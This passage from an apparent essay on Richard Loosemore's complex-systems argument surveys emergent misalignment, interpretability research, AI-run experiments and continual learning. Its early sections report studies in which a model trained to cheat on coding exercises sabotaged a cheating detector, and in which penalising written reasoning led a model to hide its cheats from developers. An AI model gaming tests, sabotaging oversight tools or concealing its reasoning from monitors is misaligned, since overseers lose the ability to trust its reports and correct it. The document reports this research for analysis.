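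Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as very surprising. This makes the result weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, almost by definition, and it counts against the view that training keeps a system's behaviour sensible by default. The training worked as intended, but many different settings of the weights will produce insecure code, and the 6,000 examples did not specify what the model should say about dinner guests. The network with two cues went wrong for the same reason.

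Follow-up studies made this surprising effect partly predictable. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. It appeared in up to 40 per cent of responses, and even a model with half a billion weights showed it. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse it.

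In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic showed that broader misalignment could also arise in more realistic training. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it became more willing to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated. This is consistent with the security class result, where a legitimate request also prevented misalignment. Nobody derived these results from the update rule, but after seeing a few cases researchers could make good guesses about the next.

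### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

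Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its cheats at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

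If the number of cheats rose in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have seen cheating fall by about 10% when it had risen by 26%.

Unlike the effect of insecure code, the direction of this change is easy to derive, even without knowing the individual weights. Suppose that each round of training makes a type of answer more or less common in proportion to its average score. At the start, 50 per cent of answers are honest attempts, which score 0.5 on average because half of them fail. Another 40 per cent are open cheats, which the reasoning mentions and which score 0.6 after the penalty. The other 10 per cent are silent cheats, which score 1. After five rounds, honest attempts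 make up 11 per cent of answers, open cheats 21 per cent and silent cheats 68 per cent. OpenAI researchers had also seen models hide their intentions under this kind of pressure in March 2025, and Google avoids deliberately penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

To do the calculation, a developer must first measure the starting shares and the scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. Until now, according to the paper, qualitative arguments have dominated the subject. With such measurements, developers might be able to forecast the spread of an unwanted trait while it is still rare. But they would have to choose which traits to measure, and Betley's survey suggests that even specialists may not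 think of the right ones.

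## Can a trained network be taken apart into understandable pieces?

Developers who can't list every unwanted trait in advance can instead try to identify the computations that a trained network performs. This is the aim of interpretability research, and its results bear directly on Loosemore's argument. In his concept-builder example, he imagined a mind that is 99 per cent understandable but loses most of its intelligence without the other 1 per cent, which has no meaning at the level of concepts. In 2008 nobody had a working machine on which to check this, but today's networks are capable enough to make the check worthwhile.

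To take a network apart into understandable pieces, researchers must describe each part's job briefly, but precisely enough to predict when the part will act. Together, the descriptions must also account for the behavior of the whole network. If researchers replace the parts' outputs with values calculated from the descriptions, the network should behave almost as it did before. If they remove one part, the network should lose roughly what that part's description implies. The descriptions must be brief because an exact copy of a layer would pass every replacement test without explaining anything.

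### A network that adds

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues met this standard for a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums. At first it memorised these and got most of the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all of the others right too.

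Nanda's team worked out its method from the finished weights. The network turned each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that counting up by 1 means turning through an angle w, and 113 turns lead back to the start. The network stored the number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and did the same for b. Its hidden units then combined these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

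cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the angle of the sum. To score a possible answer c, the output layer used a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. But with a single value of k, the highest-scoring wrong answers get cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.6.

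The team then tested this account. A formula made of sines and cosines for a single k closely matched the behaviour of 433 of the 512 hidden units. When the researchers replaced those units' outputs with the formula's values and left the other 79 units unchanged, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage, but removing the other 51 all at once reduced the loss by 70 per cent. In this network, much of what the explanation left out was slightly harmful noise, which is the opposite of what Loosemore expected.

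But nobody had predicted this method from the training rule. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn a different method for the same sums. Researchers therefore have to look inside each network to find out which method it uses.

### When concepts share neurons

Larger networks are harder to interpret partly because many of their neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) called such neurons polysemantic and gave the example of a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

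The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give the concepts directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first concept is present, the neurons take the values (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and replacing the negative values with zero gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are present together, the neurons take the values (½, √3/2), and the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so both concepts appear at half strength. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but the first neuron is confusing to study alone because all three concepts affect it.

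A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the list x of activations in a layer as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is constant, the d's are learned directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and the f's say how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises the error of this sum plus a charge of λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), which pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers then look for the meaning of each direction, or feature. In 2024 Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer.

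Many features have jobs that people can describe, but they did badly as replacements for a layer's actual output. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders into a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Bushnaq added that researchers usually reported the damage in a way that made it look small. For example, suppose that a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 5.0 when someone deletes a layer's output, and falls back to 2.3 when the autoencoder's version is put in its place. The autoencoder scores 90 per cent, because it avoids 2.7 of the 3.0 points of added loss. But by Hoffmann's formula, with size and data in the best proportion, a developer could reach a loss of 2.3 with about an eightieth of the computation needed for 2.0. A score of 90 per cent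 is therefore compatible with Loosemore's picture, in which a small remainder accounts for much of what a system does.

In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind that included Nanda reported disappointing results on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. A simple probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's raw activations, did almost perfectly, even on requests disguised in ways that were absent from its training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. The simple probe's success suggests that the autoencoder had lost or scattered information that was easy to read in the original network, and that at least some of the unexplained remainder was therefore due to the autoencoder.

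### Tracing circuits

Identifying a model's features doesn't explain how they work together. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at a single answer. They trained a set of 30 million features to replace part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, and these led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

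They also found how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the total, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. This method differs from the one Nanda's network uses, and also from the explanation the model gives when asked, which is that it carries the 1.

The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Each graph includes error terms for what the features don't capture. The researchers also took as given which earlier words the model attends to, so a graph cannot explain behavior that depends mainly on how those words are selected. When they replaced all the corresponding layers of a smaller model, the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's only about half the time.

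OpenAI tried to train models whose parts would be easier to separate. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues described small language models they had trained with almost all weights fixed at zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. One model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end. The model could still do the task with only this circuit left, and failed when the researchers removed the circuit and left everything else.

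On simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Loosemore might say the extra computation is needed because sparsity removes messy connections that are useful. But some of it is surely due to hardware and training methods developed for ordinary networks, and Gao's group found that larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and simplicity.

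### The return to single neurons

By 2026 some researchers doubted that neurons were as tangled as they had seemed, and returned to the ones in the layers between a transformer's attention steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits directly.

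In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition but now thinks he misread that evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

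When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In his most interesting experiment, he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as all cars where a larger network had neurons for many specific kinds. If networks deal with a lack of space by superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things instead. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026).

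Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Explanations like this are easy to find after the fact, because two or three associations can connect almost any pair of words. A researcher who looks for a connection will therefore seldom call a neuron arbitrary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore.

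In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published stricter tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations at each step, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This increase is not negligible, though they call it modest. On a loss of 2.0 it comes to about 0.06, roughly the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. By Hoffmann's formula, a developer could reach the higher loss with about a third of the computation. The remaining neurons kept their real values, so the test shows that few neurons matter at any moment, but not that anyone understands them.

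Two other tests used descriptions of neurons that AI agents had written from experiments. Given a description, another model could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is an easy contrast, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random one than from one about Utah. The harder test switched a neuron off and put in values simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. This is the closest anyone has come to applying the full criterion to neurons in a large model, but it tested them one at a time. If someone replaced all of them together, the errors could largely cancel or could build up from layer to layer.

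Anthropic's researchers also found support for Cammarata. Earlier work mostly examined what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what it contributes to the output when it does. They read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

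They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

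### How the labels combine

Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. The *Media Monitor* summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, while Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models.

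Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can't measure the same thing. Someone could know what almost every neuron in a network does and still have no idea how the network reached a particular output. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

One difficulty is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the Goodfire test on 23 open models, this time measuring how many neurons each needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds a label, someone could read the labels for the first set in about a working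 week, but would need nearly five months for the second. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary models tested. The original test left a shared group of neurons untouched, and counting it raises the share kept in the model Goodfire used from 7.8 to 18 per cent.

Interactions between the pieces may be a bigger obstacle than the number of pieces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. He trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task, but when he added them together, the model did a third, unrelated task. Knowing what each vector did alone did not help predict their combined effect. This shows that nothing in the network prevents such combinations. It doesn't show that the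 model's own signals often combine this way, because Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors that did.

Individual neurons could also be easy to interpret even if other parts of the network are not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, arguing that storing concepts there in overlapping combinations would cause too much noise. But she thinks networks do overlap concepts in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries signals between layers, where space is much scarcer.

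The choice of texts to study also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate for that text but miss those cases.

### A chip that people already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this kind of research on the MOS 6502, the processor behind several early home computers. Engineers know the purpose of all its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip, using the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its "behaviours".

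They removed each transistor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because each was part of a simple circuit, perhaps one that adds two digits, which that game needs at the start. A careless observer could wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they have no special connection with brightness. Other methods picked out real signals, such as the chip's clock, but none revealed how the chip stores numbers, adds them and carries out instructions.

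A removal test can thus give a clear result that leads researchers to mislabel a part. Testing a fourth game would have shown that many of the Donkey Kong transistors were not specific to Donkey Kong. This is a good reason to test descriptions of neurons on texts unlike those used to write them. Removal can also mislead because a model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

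People designed the 6502 in separate, sensible modules, but the study's methods still missed them. So when a method finds no meaning in part of a network, that is weak evidence that there is none.

### What is left over

Researchers have found a few parts that fit Loosemore's description well. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported that language models have a handful of activations that are sometimes 100,000 times larger than the others and hardly change with the text. When they set four of these to zero in a model with 7 billion weights, its performance collapsed. The same year Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight could leave a model of that size unable to produce sensible text and reduce it to guessing on tests. An engineer who built a clean version from the concepts alone would not have thought to include these activations or weights.

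But Sun's group soon found that replacing the four activations with their average values left performance almost unchanged. The activations work as fixed settings that influence where the model directs its attention. They don't represent concepts, but they do have a function, like a cooling fan in a computer. Loosemore's remaining 1 per cent would have to be harder to explain than these activations.

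Much of the rest may not matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look meaningful but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such connections can arise because many features share the same channel. Like the 51 extra frequencies in Nanda's network, they make a network harder to understand without making it more capable.

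To tell the possibilities apart, researchers could first replace every part of the network they can describe with values simulated from its description, all at the same time, while leaving the undescribed remainder at its real values. If the network then did badly, the descriptions would be at fault, and it would be too early to draw conclusions about the remainder. If it did well, the researchers could delete the remainder. If the network lost no ability, measured on long and unfamiliar tasks as well as by average error, the remainder would be noise. If deleting the remainder did damage but replacing it with average values did not, it would be housekeeping of the sort that Sun found.

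A remainder is difficult to interpret when the network needs its changing values. It might be Loosemore's 1 per cent, or researchers might not have worked on it long enough. Several teams could study it with different methods and record how much of the damage stayed unexplained as they spent more effort. If the unexplained part kept shrinking, or each method left a different part unexplained, the problem would lie in the methods. If it levelled off and every team failed to explain the same units, Loosemore's case would look much stronger. The teams should also test their methods on networks made by translating a known program directly into weights, to see how often the methods fail to explain something that has a known explanation.

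Such a study would take a long time, and one of the largest interpretability teams, at Anthropic, no longer focuses mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly need ways to catch misbehaviour by examining a model's internals, even if they understand only part of the network.

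## What failure and success say about the argument

In 2008 Loosemore had no capable trained network to look inside, so he appealed to the history of AI research. He said researchers had spent fifty years starting new approaches and dropping them when they stalled. In his view, they had made small advances in particular areas but had never combined these into a general intelligence. He said this was exactly what one should expect if the complex systems problem was real.

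He also thought that the researchers affected would not recognise the problem. A team whose project stalls can say that it needs more time, or that AI is harder than anyone thought, and both explanations are easier to accept than that the whole method is wrong. If researchers carried on as before, he wrote, they would "never come across any clear evidence" that he was right.

Wilson had noticed the same habit in October 2005, writing that it was hard to find anyone who would admit to having tried to build an AGI and failed. People usually said they had run out of time, money or staff, or that they expected to succeed in a few more years. But such excuses are sometimes true. For decades, people working on neural networks blamed slow computers and small datasets for their poor results, and they turned out to be largely right.

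### How much a long failure proves

Loosemore's two claims seem to conflict. If his theory predicts failure, the failure that occurred looks like evidence, yet he said no clear evidence would appear. Both claims can be true if a long failure was likely whether or not he was right, but then the fifty years of failure are only weak evidence for his theory.

Some illustrative numbers show how little. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.3 that the complex systems problem is real. If it is, they think the chance of a long run of failures is 0.95. If it isn't, they still put that chance at 0.8, because weak hardware would also have held everyone back. After seeing the failures, their probability should be

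0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.34

So half a century of failure moves them from 30 per cent to 34. The result depends heavily on how likely failure would have been anyway:

| Chance of long failure if the problem isn't real | Probability of the problem after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |

For designs like today's, even 0.8 looks too low. DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 did about 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have needed almost 19 years, and Porter was hoping to start on machines that cost at most $100,000. But not everyone believed that intelligence needed so much computing. Herbert Simon, who told the story of the two watchmakers, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Anyone that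 optimistic about the usual methods should have used a figure from the bottom of the table and treated the failures as much stronger evidence.

Loosemore might object that AI had failed many times, not once. If ten projects had failed independently, each with the chances in the first example, the probability would rise from 0.3 to about 0.7. But the projects of any one period used similar computers and often similar ideas, so their failures had common causes and are much weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

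Success must be evidence that the problem isn't real. With the same numbers, success has a probability of 0.05 if the problem is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so a success would lower the probability that the problem is real from 0.3 to about 0.1. This is a much bigger change than failure produces, because success is more surprising.

### A hundred designs a week

Loosemore's remedy was the software he had proposed in October 2005 for comparing a hundred complete designs a week. It would let a researcher vary the local mechanisms and see what happened inside each design. He was mainly looking for stable designs, meaning ones that kept working while they learned and dealt with the real world. In 2007 he called this approach "theoretical psychology" because he wanted the designs to stay close to human cognition. He said people had tried something similar a few times before and had quickly got impressive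 results.

He thought his opponents could use the tools too. A supporter of logic-based AI could build a logical design in the same software, but would then be "embarrassed into showing" how it worked with real senses and movement.

Wilson denied that the approach was new. In his first reply that day, he listed researchers, including John Holland, who had been trying out mixtures of local mechanisms for at least two decades. Holland's classifier systems are sets of rules that compete and evolve. In his second reply, Wilson added Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Lenat had tried hundreds of handwritten rules and many changes of structure, guiding the search while the program explored nearby variations by itself. Wilson said that builders usually fell back on this kind of trial and error when a system disappointed them.

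Loosemore had asked for systematic variation across many complete systems. Eurisko doesn't quite fit that request, because Lenat developed a single system step by step. Its history also supports Loosemore's argument fairly well, because Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982 but never grew into anything general. Lenat moved on to writing down common-sense knowledge by hand.

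Wilson's better objection was about the size of the search. People can invent and enter new designs only so fast, so a hundred a week would have to be either very simple or very similar to one another. At that rate, a researcher could try all 4,096 combinations of 12 yes-or-no choices in about nine months. With 20 choices there are just over a million combinations, which would take about 200 years. If each choice had a separate effect, 20 comparisons would be enough, but Loosemore's whole argument was that such choices interact. Wilson allowed that the plan could work if someone already had all the essential modules and only needed to find the right way to connect them, but then the hard work would be making the modules.

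A week's test has another problem, which Wilson didn't raise. Loosemore expected a bad design to run well for a while before it stopped working. If he was right, the test would pass many of the designs he most wanted to catch.

### How researchers experiment now

AI research has since become much more experimental, though not quite in the way Loosemore wanted. A common method is ablation, in which researchers remove or change one component of a working system, retrain it and measure the difference. They also run large searches. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one network propose designs for others and trained 12,800 of them to classify small pictures, which would have taken about two and a half years at Loosemore's rate.

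These researchers, though, start from a design that already works and improve it a little at a time. Loosemore had singled out this habit for criticism, asking why anyone would take a design that worked in narrow circumstances and try to tweak it until it worked in general ones, when everything known about other complex systems indicated that this would never succeed. The transformer is a strong counterexample. Its inventors introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. With fairly modest changes and vastly more data and computation, it became the basis of systems that write programs and prove theorems, and nobody had to make it more like a human mind to get there.

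AI systems now choose many of the experiments themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they do this on eight research problems, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor and 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

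Efficiency is the computing time the expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs, so a model that needs 20 hours when the expert needs 40 gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing the models used, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

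This removes much of Wilson's objection about how fast people can invent designs. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, so a hundred attempts by the model would cost about $28,000. But each attempt involves a fairly small, well-defined problem, whereas Loosemore wanted to compare whole minds.

In one side experiment, the researchers gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the error that is unavoidable because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The models can therefore often tell roughly what a change to a design will do before anyone tries it, which would be surprising if Loosemore were right, but their predictions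 are not accurate enough to replace the trial.

The models did less than the best human experts to rule out chance. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

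All of this depends on having a score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but one would expect a drop. General intelligence has no agreed score either, and Loosemore would probably have said that people who tune their systems to a score will miss whatever the score leaves out.

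### The challenge of 2005

Loosemore had also used his imaginary complexity theorist to set conditions for a convincing success. A real system had to form new abstract concepts, far removed from its original programming, by interacting with a rich environment, and it could not contain any code likely to make it complex.

Some of the best evidence on new concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without copying human games. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network that did not appear in human play, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four then got better at solving positions that involved those concepts. AlphaZero had therefore formed new, teachable abstractions by interacting with an environment. But the abstractions were about chess, the game it was learning, so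 they don't meet the condition about distance.

Language models do much better on distance. Their programmers wrote code to predict the next word and later to reward good answers, but that code contained nothing about geometry or molecules. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and the system keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of its kind, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026 *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentioned in passing that AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a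 remarkable clip".

Those proofs are awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, but less so for Loosemore, who always thought that AGI was possible.

Solving a hard problem does not prove that a system formed a new concept, because it may have cleverly combined old ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature for the ideas behind 540 of the solutions that models submitted. It found no entirely new component in any of them, and most of the better solutions combined existing methods. But the human experts' solutions contained no entirely new component either, and 72 per cent were combinations, so Loosemore can hardly demand more originality from AI systems than experts normally show.

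AI systems look weaker when they have to decide what is worth studying. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Experts often disagree about this too. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals, and built a test from 92 of these comparisons. Other researchers agree with the recorded choices only an estimated 77 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but were much worse at predicting particular approaches. This comparison is an imperfect test of judgement, since a better idea might be one that nobody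 thought of.

Models partly meet the condition about the environment. They learn first from text, which records people's contact with the world. Developers then train them further through real interaction, mostly with computers, on tasks such as running programs and correcting the errors.

Today's systems clearly fail the last condition. A language model in training arguably has all four of the features that Loosemore warned about, so it has many mechanisms liable to make it complex. Nobody has built the machine he asked for, with a clean design and new concepts of its own. The successes of 2025 and 2026 therefore don't show that intelligence is possible without tangled mechanisms, and if anything they suggest that it needs them. But they are strong evidence against his belief that people couldn't build intelligence by extending designs that worked on narrower tasks.

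### Learning after release

Loosemore could still say that these systems have not faced the real test. In his reply to Porter, he predicted that the effects of complexity would take over once a machine was left to keep learning on its own for a lifetime. Today's models mostly stop learning, in the sense that their weights stop changing, before anyone uses them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem write in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that a deployed agent is usually as capable on its last day as on its first. If it works out how to handle a difficult request today, it has to work it out again when the same request comes in tomorrow.

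Whether this counts as protecting the machine from complexity depends on why developers do it, and some of their reasons are practical. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, not the computing time. By then people have tested those exact weights, attacked them to look for weaknesses and built other software around them, and changing them puts all of that in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file that its developers released, and proves that the training cannot alter that file. This is close to Wilson's idea of fixing one property in advance and leaving the rest free, though the property here concerns a file rather than the model's goals.

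The other main reason is closer to what Loosemore feared. When a network learns something new, the changes can damage what it already knows, as happened to the two-weight network that trained only on new cases. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, call this catastrophic forgetting the central obstacle in their field. After learning k tasks in turn, a model should keep the total

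L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

low, where Lᵢ is its expected loss on task i, even though it can no longer see most of the data from the earlier tasks. According to studies they survey, further training can erode a model's general abilities, its willingness to follow instructions and its safety training. In models with between 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more.

Forgetting can be reduced, though. Hou and colleagues describe one study in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned from large amounts of new text with very little forgetting, because the researchers mixed in a small amount of the old text. In another study, part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the models still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed largely prevented this. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers also seems to cause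 less forgetting than training on examples someone else wrote.

Training is also a fairly severe test of Loosemore's prediction. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. All four features were active throughout, and the network did not seize up. Loosemore could reasonably reply that developers protect a network during training. They usually mix the text thoroughly, so that the network's surroundings hardly change, and make smaller updates towards the end. They also monitor the loss and go back to an earlier version if it suddenly jumps.

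Many developers now give the model an external memory instead of changing its weights. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a system of this kind, tested one on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent tried every task four times, and after each attempt it wrote a short rule for that situation, which it could look up later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without this memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent then faced the same task again. Even with the answers, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory had never solved.

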